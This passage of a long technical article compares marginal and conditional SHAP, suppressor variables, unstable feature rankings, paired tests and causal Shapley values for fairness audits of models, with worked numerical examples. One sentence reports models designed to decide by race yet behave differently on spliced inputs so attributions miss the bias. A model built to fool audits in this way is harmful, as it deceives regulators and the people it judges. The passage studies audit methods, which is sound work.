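f(x_i, rest) = f(x_i′, rest) for all x_i, x_i′ and rest  ⇒  score of i is 0
```

Requiring a zero score for features the function ignores is compatible with the statistical association property, which requires a zero score for features unrelated to the target. The conflict over suppressors comes from requirements like the sensitivity axiom, under which a feature that changes the output must get a non-zero score. Anyone who wants attributions to describe the function also needs a requirement of this kind.

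Conditional SHAP violates the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, using a penalty that pushes weights to zero. Of ten features, the model kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a fairness analysis could therefore flag a feature even after a company had complied with a requirement to keep it out of its model.

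### A score for a feature that the model ignores

On this view, a score for an ignored feature is the real false positive. To see where it comes from, let x1 and x2 be Gaussian features with mean zero, standard deviation one and a correlation of 0.8, and let the model be f = x1. For a case with x2 = 1, the expected outputs under conditional SHAP are

```
nothing known:    E[f] = 0
x2 known:         E[f | x2 = 1] = 0.8
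x1 known:         E[f | x1] = x1
both known:       E[f | x1, x2 = 1] = x1
```

The Shapley value averages the contribution of x2 over the two orders:

```
conditional SHAP for x2 = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(x1 − x1) = 0.4
marginal SHAP for x2    = ½(0 − 0)   + ½(x1 − x1) = 0
```

When x2 comes first, conditional SHAP uses it to predict x1, which moves the expected output by 0.8. Marginal SHAP draws x1 from all cases regardless of x2's value, so the expected output stays at zero.

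The error can be large. Conditional SHAP gives x1 a score of x1 − 0.4x2. When x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 1, x1 therefore gets zero, although it is the only feature the model uses, and x2 gets all the credit. Audits often rank features by the average size of their scores, and by that measure x2 would have about 36 per cent of the total.

The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero give x2 a nonzero score, though the model ignores it. The pattern for x2 is its covariance with the output, 0.8, and the average output among cases with x2 = 1 is also 0.8. These scores are consistent with the statistical association property, because if x1 predicts the target, x2 will normally be associated with the target too. Conditional SHAP does worse. It violates that property by scoring suppressors, and it violates the dummy axiom by scoring ignored features.

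Conditional SHAP can even give importance to a variable that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health-survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then used marginal and conditional SHAP to explain the model in terms of these four features and body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional SHAP made it look important because it correlates with the other features.

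### Malware detectors

The same problem has come up in computer security, where analysts use SHAP to check whether a detector has learnt to recognize malicious behavior. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove the result above for any model that uses a feature B and ignores a feature R. Conditional SHAP gives R half the amount by which knowing R shifts the expected output, so the sign of R's score depends on the dataset. If the correlation in the Gaussian example were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the ignored feature would get a score of −0.4 for the same model and case. A file property could count towards malware in one collection and against it in another, even though the detector ignores it.

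They also prove that when m features contain exactly the same information and the model uses one of them, each feature gets 1/m of the credit.

Mohseni and colleagues ran their experiments on three collections of Windows program files, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. They trained a detector on each collection with LightGBM and another with XGBoost, two programs that build detectors out of many decision trees. All six detectors were accurate, with a probability between 0.953 and 0.996 of ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one. The groups of features were clearly dependent on one another, as the proofs require. When the researchers added one exact copy of each of 20 features to EMBER-2018, the total score of the originals under LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5 per cent against a predicted 50, and the copies received 2.26. With up to 100 copies per group,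 the average loss was 44.6 per cent for LightGBM and 37.9 per cent for XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups losing more than 80 per cent and others gaining.

These experiments support less than the paper's summary suggests. Mohseni and colleagues prove that unused features get credit and that the sign can flip, but they do not measure either effect in their detectors. Even the result with copies is ambiguous, because they describe the detectors as fixed but explain the XGBoost results by how the program chooses between identical features when it builds its trees. A detector built before the copies existed could not have made such choices. If they refitted the detectors with the copies included, the new detectors may use some of the copies, and a score for those would be correct on the functional view. The diabetes and mortality models are better evidence of credit for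 unused features, since their weights show which features they ignore.

### Impossible inputs

Marginal SHAP has a serious problem of its own because it combines values from different cases. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a handwritten digit. Some pixels come from one image and the rest from another, and the result is not a digit. A neural network has not been trained on such inputs, so it may give any output for them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate conditional SHAP properly. Aas, Jullum and Løland, for example, proposed several ways to sample the missing features given the known ones. Janzing and colleagues regard this work as an improvement in the wrong direction.

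Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional SHAP on artificial data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features followed the opposite value, and a detector learnt to identify these outliers perfectly. A good explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate. Marginal SHAP failed because it combines features from different cases, and mixing features from a 0 case and a 1 case creates an outlier, which the detector responds to. It described the function accurately, but on inputs that had little to do with why the original case was unusual.

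In their other test, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the marginal SHAP score for sex fell to zero. Conditional SHAP explained both networks in much the same way. They conclude that marginal SHAP can hide a bias. A defender of marginal SHAP would say that the second network presumably reconstructs sex from other features, and that an audit should report this as the use of proxies. That reply does not cover deliberate deception. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that decide real cases entirely by a sensitive feature such as race but behave differently on spliced cases, so that the feature gets no credit.

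Audits sometimes need impossible inputs, which is the best answer to the complaint about using them. In *Supervising Feature Influence*, Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018) consider credit applicants among whom the young have low incomes and the old have high ones. One model uses only income, a second only age, and a third both. They make nearly the same predictions for real applicants, so an auditor can tell the models apart only by testing unusual applicants, such as a young person with a high income. Conditional SHAP gives the same explanation to models that agree on all real data. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage for an auditor who has to find out whether a lender uses age.

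However, Sen and colleagues concede, with a proof, that if the altered records fall where there is hardly any real data, any model has a counterpart that agrees with it on almost all real cases but relies on the feature to a very different degree. Ordinary training does not favor either model. An auditor who measures reliance in such regions learns something true about this particular model, but a retrained model might rely on the feature differently. They propose having someone label a sample of the unusual cases and training on those too.

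The complaint is strongest against flexible models with many closely related inputs. It is weaker when the changed record is still an ordinary one. For example, a marker reading of 14.5 is ordinary for both women and men, so changing the entry for sex at that reading creates nothing strange. The complaint is also weaker against linear models, because the change has the same effect whatever the other inputs are.

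Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs only if one can estimate how the features depend on each other. The simplest way is to average the model's output over cases that share the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in a record is unique, each feature alone identifies that record, so all features get equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data can cause this. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as similar.

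Others have tried to reconcile the two versions. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens the dummy axiom so that it guarantees a feature a zero only if neither the model's output nor the probability of the data varies with that feature. In the example with f = x1, the guarantee would not cover x2, because some combinations of x1 and x2 are more probable than others. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits the value into a contribution from the model and one from the dependence between features. This seems more helpful for an audit, because a report that x2 gets 0 from the model and 0.4 from its correlation with x1 would mislead few people.

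### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. When an applicant is refused a loan, the explanation should describe the bank's model. They trained a model on loans from an online lender, ranked each applicant's features by each version of SHAP, and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. Following the marginal SHAP ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. For a biological example, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional SHAP ranking recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model used only a few genes from each correlated group and conditional SHAP spread the credit to the others.

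Each test measures what the winning method was designed to do. The loan test checks functional reliance by changing inputs one at a time and recording the output, so marginal SHAP was almost certain to win. The gene test favors spreading credit among correlated genes, but it does not check for suppressors. Conditional SHAP would still give a score to a gene that only cancelled noise in another. "True to the data" is therefore a weaker condition than the one Haufe and colleagues demand. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal SHAP did about as well when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating conditional SHAP took six hours.

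Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They propose a checklist for authors to report what they chose. This is sensible advice for someone publishing scores, but an auditor with a definite question can do better than state a preference, because some methods are wrong for some questions, as conditional SHAP is for finding out whether a bank's software reads the entry for age.

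### Reliance and encoding

The functional view now also guides work on the inside of neural networks. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate what a model represents from what it relies on. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender internally without basing its score on it. To test reliance, they ask whether the answer would change if the concept changed. They split the network at some layer into a part that produces the activations z and a part that turns z into an output. If the second part is linear, with weights w, and the concept corresponds to a direction v (how to estimate v is a problem in itself), then moving the activations a distance d along v changes the output by

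```
d · (w · v)
```

When w and v are perpendicular, the output does not depend on the concept, even if the concept is easy to read from the activations. This is the internal version of f = x1, where x2 is correlated with x1 but has no effect on the output.

Fel and colleagues turn this test into a training method by penalizing the squared attribution to an unwanted concept. They report that the penalty reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while preserving general capabilities. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept after training.

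The phrase "if the concept changed" is ambiguous when a model uses a suppressor. In the heartbeat example of Haufe and colleagues, the model subtracts channel 2 from channel 1. Changing channel 2 alone, along (0, 1), shifts the output by −1 per unit. A change in the heartbeat moves both channels, along (1, 1), and leaves the output unchanged. The model therefore relies on the channel that measures the heartbeat, but not on the heartbeat itself. In the blood-marker model, a penalty on reliance would do harm if it pushed the weight on sex to zero, because that would remove the correction for men's higher readings.

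Haufe and colleagues can reply that a true statement about the function may still fail to answer the auditor's question, which is often about people. Suppose a regulator asks whether a model puts women at a disadvantage. Changing the entry for sex changes the blood-marker model's output, even though that model gives men and women the same result on average. The same change has no effect on a moving company's model that uses only lifting ability, even though that model may turn down most of the women who apply. Datta and colleagues would tell the regulator to measure influence on the gap between the groups instead. They accept that influence is only a diagnostic tool, and leave the question of when using a proxy amounts to discrimination to law and policy.

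## The view that audits should rest on behaviour and outcomes instead of attributions

Other researchers doubt that a score from one trained model can support an audit finding, even when the auditor knows what the score measures. Both views so far assume that it can. Retraining the same kind of model on the same data can reorder the scores, and two models in which a feature has the same score can respond to it in opposite ways. An auditor could instead test directly how a model's outputs change with its inputs and how its decisions differ between groups.

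### Retraining can reverse a ranking

Suppose a lender's records contain income and the ratio of debt to income, and the two are closely correlated. A model may predict defaults about equally well by relying mostly on either one, and chance events during training can decide which it is. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no importance ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

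- Faithful: if one feature has a higher score than another in a given model, the ranking for that model puts it first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

To prove this, suppose two models are equally good, and income has a higher score than the debt ratio in the first but a lower one in the second. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a faithful ranking puts the debt ratio first for the second model, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the debt ratio comes first.

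The proof assumes only that the two models exist, so it isn't specific to SHAP. Caraker and colleagues argue that this assumption holds whenever two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure is random and has no built-in preference between them. By symmetry, each feature then ranks above the other in half of all training runs. The assumption fails if training is deterministic. When they turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 runs produced the same ranking.

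A high correlation between two features is not enough to make their importance ranking vary between models. In a breast cancer dataset, two size measurements, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and the order never changed.

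### The theorem about fairness audits

Caraker and colleagues apply this to audits for proxies, which are features that can stand in for a protected attribute. Let feature j be a proxy for race, such as zip code, and feature k an ordinary feature correlated with it, such as income bracket. The auditor flags the model if j ranks above k. According to their theorem, the finding from a single model is a coin flip if the correlation exceeds some threshold and the two features have similar importance, in the sense that

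```
|μ_j − μ_k| < z · σ_jk / √M
```

Here μ_j and μ_k are the features' average scores over training runs, σ_jk is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, z is 1.96 for a conventional 5 per cent test, and M is the number of models, in this case one.

This condition is too loose for the conclusion. A formula elsewhere in the same paper gives the chance that a single run reverses the average order as roughly Φ(−|μ_j − μ_k|/σ_jk), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This chance is 50 per cent when the average scores are equal, 31 per cent when they differ by half a standard deviation, 16 per cent when they differ by one, and under 3 per cent just inside the limit of 1.96. The finding is a coin flip only if the two features are equally important on average, although even a 16 per cent chance of the opposite finding would worry most regulators.

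The theorem also applies only to audits that compare the proxy with another feature. It does not cover audits that flag every model in which zip code scores above a fixed level, or that test whether the model uses zip code at all.

Rankings also matter to applicants, because lenders in the United States must tell people why they refused them credit. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43 per cent would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would barely change what an applicant could do about the refusal.

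### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68 per cent), at least one such pair had an unstable order, meaning that more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the rest about which feature ranked higher.

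One unstable pair is enough to put a dataset in the 68 per cent, so the proportion depends heavily on the number of features. It was 12 of 34 for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of 43 for the others. The paper presents 68 per cent as a lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true disagreement rate is 10 per cent. But false positives are also likely. By the paper's figures, a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs will probably have some that cross it by chance. The survey is good evidence that closely related features often change places, but it does not estimate how often this happens to the protected attributes and proxies that auditors care about.

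### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose keeping attributions but making them more stable. They train many models with different random seeds, average the absolute SHAP values for each feature, and report features as tied if the averages are too close to separate. The resulting ranking is more stable but incomplete, because tied features are left unordered. In German credit data, averaging 25 models reduced disagreement about one pair of features from 40 per cent to zero. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, disagreement fell only from 45 to 30 per cent. By their formula, that pair needs about 120 models.

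An average over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. But a loan applicant is assessed by one model, and a faithful ranking of that model's inputs can be correct even if another training run would have given a different one. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. An auditor who gave up attributions would still have this problem. If one model relies mostly on zip code and a retrained version relies mostly on income, changing the inputs will also give different results for the two, because they behave differently.

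Averaging attributions over many models does not correct the attributions given to suppressors. In Wilming and colleagues' Gaussian example, where x2 only cancels noise in x1, the features have a correlation of 0.53, so they would count as a correlated pair in the survey. But they are not interchangeable, because a single set of weights is best and every model fitted to enough data comes close to it. The average absolute marginal SHAP value is about 0.79 for x1 and 0.40 for x2, whether the auditor trains one model or a thousand. Taking absolute values also hides x2's negative weight, which might have made the auditor suspicious.

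### Equal scores and opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem that arises even if nobody retrains the model. It considers attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" has a different meaning here, namely that the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a baseline, usually the training data. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP does not, because it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores.

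A model with one feature, income, shows what goes wrong. Completeness fixes its score:

```
score of income = f(x) − average of f over the baseline
```

This formula does not include the slope of f at x. If an applicant's output is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income scores 0.1 whether a small rise in income would increase or reduce the output. Two models can give income the same score even if one's output rises with income near x and the other's falls, because we can adjust their outputs for people with incomes far from the applicant's until the averages match. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

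The theorem concerns someone who uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behavior near a case, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. For any decision rule based on a complete and linear method,

```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

Sensitivity is the rate of correct decisions when the model's output falls, and specificity is the rate when it rises. Tossing a coin would do as well as using the scores. The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around the case, that some baseline cases lie outside the neighborhood of interest, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any chosen behavior near the case with simple piecewise-linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, so the theorem does not apply to the linear suppressor examples.

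The rates in the theorem are also worst cases over all models in the class, so SHAP could still be useful for models that people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether the output would rise with a feature and whether it was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

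The result about direction is less damaging than it looks, because the fault lies partly in how people read the scores. The researchers took a high positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output, as some applied papers do. But even in a linear model, a feature with a negative weight has a positive marginal SHAP score for everyone whose value for that feature is below average, so the rule would do badly there too.

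The theorem limits how much anyone can infer from attribution scores. Later papers sometimes describe it wrongly. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity.

Some later work covers the additional information that would make scores useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that SHAP values, gradients and counterfactual explanations give a recipient little information about a model from a complex class, but become informative if its complexity is limited and the recipient knows the limit. Few audit reports include such information.

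*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether a feature with a low average score is safe to drop. With ordinary SHAP it may not be, because a function can depend on a feature whose score is zero for every real case. The paper guarantees that dropping the feature is safe if one shuffles each column of the data independently and computes the scores on the shuffled records. This guarantee applies only to low scores. A suppressor that the model uses will not get a low score, and the guarantee does not cover how to interpret a high one.

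Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves within a range δ, and knows that the output never changes faster than L per unit. Then n random trials detect the change with probability

```
1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n
```

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The cost rises steeply when several features may have to change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000 trials.

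### Three direct tests

For a protected attribute with two values, the auditor can run each record through the model twice, changing only that attribute, and count how often the decision changes. This paired test measures functional reliance without any attribution method.

An auditor can also compare the model's decisions across groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) list the usual criteria in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Statistical parity requires the same rate of favorable decisions in each group. Equalized odds requires the same error rates in each group, so that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a favorable decision. Predictive parity requires favorable decisions to be correct equally often in each group.

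A third option is to remove the protected attribute and retrain the model, a method that statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out.

The blood-marker model, which subtracts 4 units from men's readings, shows how the three tests work together. Suppose readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 around the earlier averages (10 for healthy women, 14 for healthy men, and 5 higher for people with the disease). The model flags anyone with a corrected reading above 12.5, while a model refitted to the marker alone uses a single cut-off of 14.5. The error rates are as follows.

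| Model | Sick women missed | Sick men missed | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and sex | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Marker alone | 40% | 1% | 1% | 40% |

The first model fails the paired test, because changing the entry for sex reverses the decision for any reading between 12.5 and 16.5. The second model has no entry for sex, so it passes, but it misses 40 per cent of sick women. A paired test therefore flags a suppressor just as marginal SHAP does, and someone who acted on it alone would swap a model with equal error rates for a much worse one. Comparing error rates before and after refitting shows that sex was correcting the marker.

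Outcome tests also have limits. Popoola and Sheppard note that the criteria conflict if the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay a loan, and in both groups a lender approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not. The error rates are equal, but the lender approves 50 per cent of group A and only 26 per cent of group B. Of those approved, 90 per cent repay in group A and 69 per cent in group B. The lender passes only the test of equal error rates, so the auditor has to decide which of the three tests matters.

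A gap between groups also does not show what caused it. Someone who saw only the second row of the table could not tell whether the model was using a proxy for sex, had learnt from too few women, or lacked a correction that it needed. An auditor can test these explanations one at a time by refitting the model, but each refit produces a new model, whose other features may take on the role of the removed feature. Error rates are also only as accurate as the recorded outcomes. If doctors had overlooked the disease in many women, some of the model's correct warnings would appear as mistakes.

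Popoola and Sheppard raise a different objection, that a model can satisfy every outcome criterion while judging groups by different standards. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group both get the loan, but the model penalizes one of them more for debt. They also argue that explanations computed after training cannot certify a model as fair, so attributions would not settle such a case. A paired test could detect the difference if the auditor also varied the amount of debt, because the applicant with the heavier penalty would lose the loan at a lower level of debt.

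### Language models that screen résumés

Paired tests are the main way of auditing language models for discrimination in hiring. Economists developed them to test human employers, sending out résumés that were identical except for a White-sounding or Black-sounding name and counting the replies. With a language model, an auditor can do this thousands of times at little cost. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 6,006 real job postings and creates four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, with one Black and one White candidate per pair, for 24,024 pairs in all. Crossing race with gender adds 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

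The findings of such audits conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes several audits. In one, which used 42 prompt templates, models gave worse advice about people whose names suggested they were women or belonged to racial minorities, and Black women fared worst. In another, with 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, models favored White female-sounding names. In a third, hiring emails favored White over Hispanic applicants, but the result depended on the wording of the prompt.

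The same summary describes a more recent study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without correction, about two of 36 would cross the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Whether the models rated applicants one by one or ranked them against each other made about as much difference as the demographic signals did. A null result does not rule out discrimination, especially if the effects are small. But the effect of rating versus ranking is a problem for anyone who prefers paired tests on the grounds that attributions depend on arbitrary choices of method, since the results of paired tests can depend on such choices too.

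Unlike changing one entry in a table, changing a first name can also alter what the résumé suggests about age, social class or religion as well as race and gender, and the auditor cannot tell which of these the model responded to. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé summaries written by language models, reduces the problem by using 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It gives the men and women of each racial group the same surnames. It still treats the group labels as shorthand for what names suggest, not as facts about applicants. Using 40 names averages out the peculiarities of any one name, but not a difference in class or age between one group's names and another's.

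The rest of the résumé can also carry information about identity. Other studies summarized in the pain-management paper found that language models respond to dialect alone, and that the prose in résumés reveals demographic identity even without the identifying details. If a résumé already suggests that the applicant is a Black woman, putting a White man's name at the top changes only part of that information. The paired test may then show little difference between the two versions, even if the model treats real Black women and White men quite differently.

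## What it means to rely on a protected attribute

People can agree on every number a model produces and still disagree about whether it uses an applicant's race or sex. An invented example, where the truth is known, makes the disagreement easier to see. An employer hires using a test. Applicants' ability, A, is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Half the applicants belong to group 0 and half to group 1, and ability has the same distribution in both. The employer records each applicant's test score, T, and group, G, and fits a model to supervisors' ratings of past employees' job performance. How the model uses G depends on whether group 1 loses 10 points in the test scores or in the supervisors' ratings.

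### One penalty in three places

In the first version the test is biased and the performance records are accurate. Perhaps the test is full of difficult prose, group 1 mostly learned the language late, and the job involves little reading. Then T = A − 10G, the target is A, and the best model adds the 10 points back:

```
prediction = T + 10G = A
```

The prediction is perfect, and a cutoff of 50 passes half of each group. G is a suppressor variable because it has no association with the target and helps only by correcting T. Marginal SHAP gives it −5 for everyone in group 0 and +5 for everyone in group 1. Two applicants with an ability of 60 therefore get the same prediction but different explanations. The one in group 0 scored 60 on the test, and SHAP explains the prediction as the average prediction of 50, plus 15 for the test, minus 5 for the group. The one in group 1 scored 50, and the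 explanation is 50, plus 5 for the test, plus 5 for the group. Changing only the entry for group moves any prediction by 10 points, which reverses the decision for the 34 per cent of applicants whose test scores lie between 40 and 50.

Suppose this alarms the employer, who deletes G. The best linear model is now 14 + 0.8T. Its average prediction is 54 for group 0 and 46 for group 1, a gap of 8 points, and 69 per cent of group 0 pass against 31 per cent of group 1. Applicants need a test score of 45 to pass, which corresponds to an ability of 45 in group 0 but 55 in group 1. Of the applicants in group 1 with an ability above 50, 38 per cent fail. The best possible model without G, linear or not, would pass the same people, because expected ability is exactly 50 at a score of 45 and rises with the score.

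In the second version, the test is accurate (T = A), but the supervisors are biased and record performance as A − 10G. The best model is T − 10G, which reproduces the supervisors' penalty. G's SHAP values are the same size as before but have the opposite sign. With a cutoff of 45, the average recorded performance, the pass rates are 69 and 31 per cent. Deleting G has the opposite result here. The test contains no information about group, so the refitted model is T − 5, and half of each group passes.

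In the third version, the test and the records include the same penalty. Both equal A − 10G, so T predicts the target perfectly and the model gives G no weight. G's SHAP value is zero and editing G doesn't change the predictions, but the predictions for group 1 are still 10 points lower on average.

| Model | SHAP for G (group 0, group 1) | Change when only G goes from 0 to 1 | Average for group 1 minus group 0 | Pass rates (group 0, group 1) |
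|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased test | −5, +5 | +10 | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Biased test, G deleted | – | 0 | −8 | 69%, 31% |
| Biased records | +5, −5 | −10 | −10 | 69%, 31% |
| Biased records, G deleted | – | 0 | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Both biased | 0, 0 | 0 | −10 | 69%, 31% |

Audits that rank features by the average size of their scores would report 5 for G whether the test or the records were biased. Refitting without G does not distinguish the two cases, because explained variance falls from 100 to 80 per cent in both. The sign of the scores shows which group the adjustment favors but not whether the adjustment is deserved. If the test were accurate and the supervisors had overrated group 1 by 10 points, the best model would again be T + 10G, with the same SHAP values as the model that corrects a biased test. Group 1 would then pass far more often than group 0 despite having no more ability.

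Attributions that satisfy the statistical association property do better on this question. The pattern for G, its covariance with the model's output, is 0 when only the test is biased and −2.5 in the other two versions, so it follows the gap between the groups. But when both the test and the records are biased, the pattern gives G a nonzero score even though the model does not use it, which defenders of the functional view object to.

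The employer can't use any of these methods to tell which version applies. The data from the third version would look the same if the groups really differed by 10 points in ability and both the test and the supervisors were accurate, and the data from the first would look the same if the test were right and the supervisors too generous to group 1. This also limits the criterion of Haufe and colleagues, since the target is whatever the supervisors wrote down. To find out whether to trust the records, the employer would need other evidence of ability, such as a trial period with blind marking.

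### Changing the entry and changing the group

The question "what happens if this applicant's group changes?" has two answers. The direct effect of group is the change in the output when someone edits the entry and leaves everything else in the record alone. The total effect is the change when the group itself is different and the test score follows, as it would for a person who had taken the same test as a member of the other group. The difference between them is the indirect effect, which travels through the test. For a move from group 0 to group 1:

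```
                   total  =  direct  +  indirect
biased test:          0   =   +10    +    −10
biased records:     −10   =   −10    +      0
both biased:        −10   =     0    +    −10
```

Haufe and colleagues and Janzing and colleagues mean different things by intervening on a feature. The biased test is Haufe and colleagues' example x1 = y − x2 with 10G in place of x2. When they write that intervening on x2 would not even affect the output, they mean a change in the world. Here, changing G from 0 to 1 lowers the test score by 10 and the model adds 10 back, so the output stays the same. Janzing and colleagues change only the model's input and draw the test score from all applicants regardless of group, so the expected output is 45 + 10 = 55 with G set to 1 and 45 with G set to 0.

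Whether a model "uses" group depends on whether two applicants count as alike when their records match or when their abilities do. Suppose two people both score 45 on the biased test, and the model passes the one in group 1 and rejects the one in group 0. To the rejected applicant, this is clearly a decision based on group. But the rejected applicant's ability is 45 and the accepted applicant's is 55. If the employer treated them alike, the abler applicant would have a grievance that comparing test scores would not reveal.

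*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that reports both effects by splitting each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The method fills in the features not yet revealed according to how they would respond if someone set the known ones. One variant averages only over orderings that put causes before their effects. For an applicant from group 1, measured from the average applicant instead of from group 0, this variant gives G a direct part of +5 and an indirect part of −5 when only the test is biased, −5 and 0 when only the records are, and 0 and −5 when both are. In the first case, G is a suppressor and its total is zero, and the two applicants with an ability of 60 now get the same explanation, with 10 points for the test and none for the group.

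Marginal SHAP can show only the direct part of a feature's effect, which Heskes and colleagues consider a shortcoming. They give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature but in practice responds only to temperature. On two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, marginal SHAP gives identical explanations, though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. They think people explain events by contrasting them with what is normal, and that season therefore belongs in the explanation. By the same reasoning, if the test carries a penalty for group membership, group belongs in the explanation even when the model ignores it.

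The method needs a causal diagram, and a wrong diagram can give wrong answers. If group and test score are related only through a common cause, such as the school an applicant attended, then changing the group does not change the score, and the total effect of G on T + 10G is +10, not zero. Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish this case from one in which group affects the score, because the correlations are the same. The variant that puts causes first has another weakness, which Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses comes up heads. When the output is 1, each toss gets a score of 1/4. Declaring that the first toss precedes the second changes the scores to 0 and 1/2, even though neither toss influences the other.

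It is also unclear what changing someone's race or sex would mean. In the invented example, the change is well defined because the formula for T contains G. A real applicant's life would have been different if they had been of another race, and nobody can say which parts of it to hold fixed. Auditors usually avoid this problem by comparing groups of real people, but the comparison gives the total effect only if nothing else accounts for the difference between the groups.

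### Deleting the attribute, or keeping it in

Most organizations respond to a high score on a protected attribute by deleting the column. In the hiring example, this did harm when the test was biased. It completely solved the problem when the records were biased, but only because no other feature was related to group. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) analyze what happens when another feature is related to group in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*.

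Their example is the interest rate on a loan. Let x1 be the applicant's relative salary, x2 a number that encodes the wealth of the neighborhood, and z the applicant's race, positive for White applicants. Clerks who discriminate charge

```
rate = base − x1 − z
```

A model fitted to their decisions with all three features reproduces this formula and gives the neighborhood no weight. Suppose salary is unrelated to race and neighborhood, while neighborhood has a correlation of r with race. If the lender removes race before fitting, the model becomes

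```
rate = base − x1 − r·x2
```

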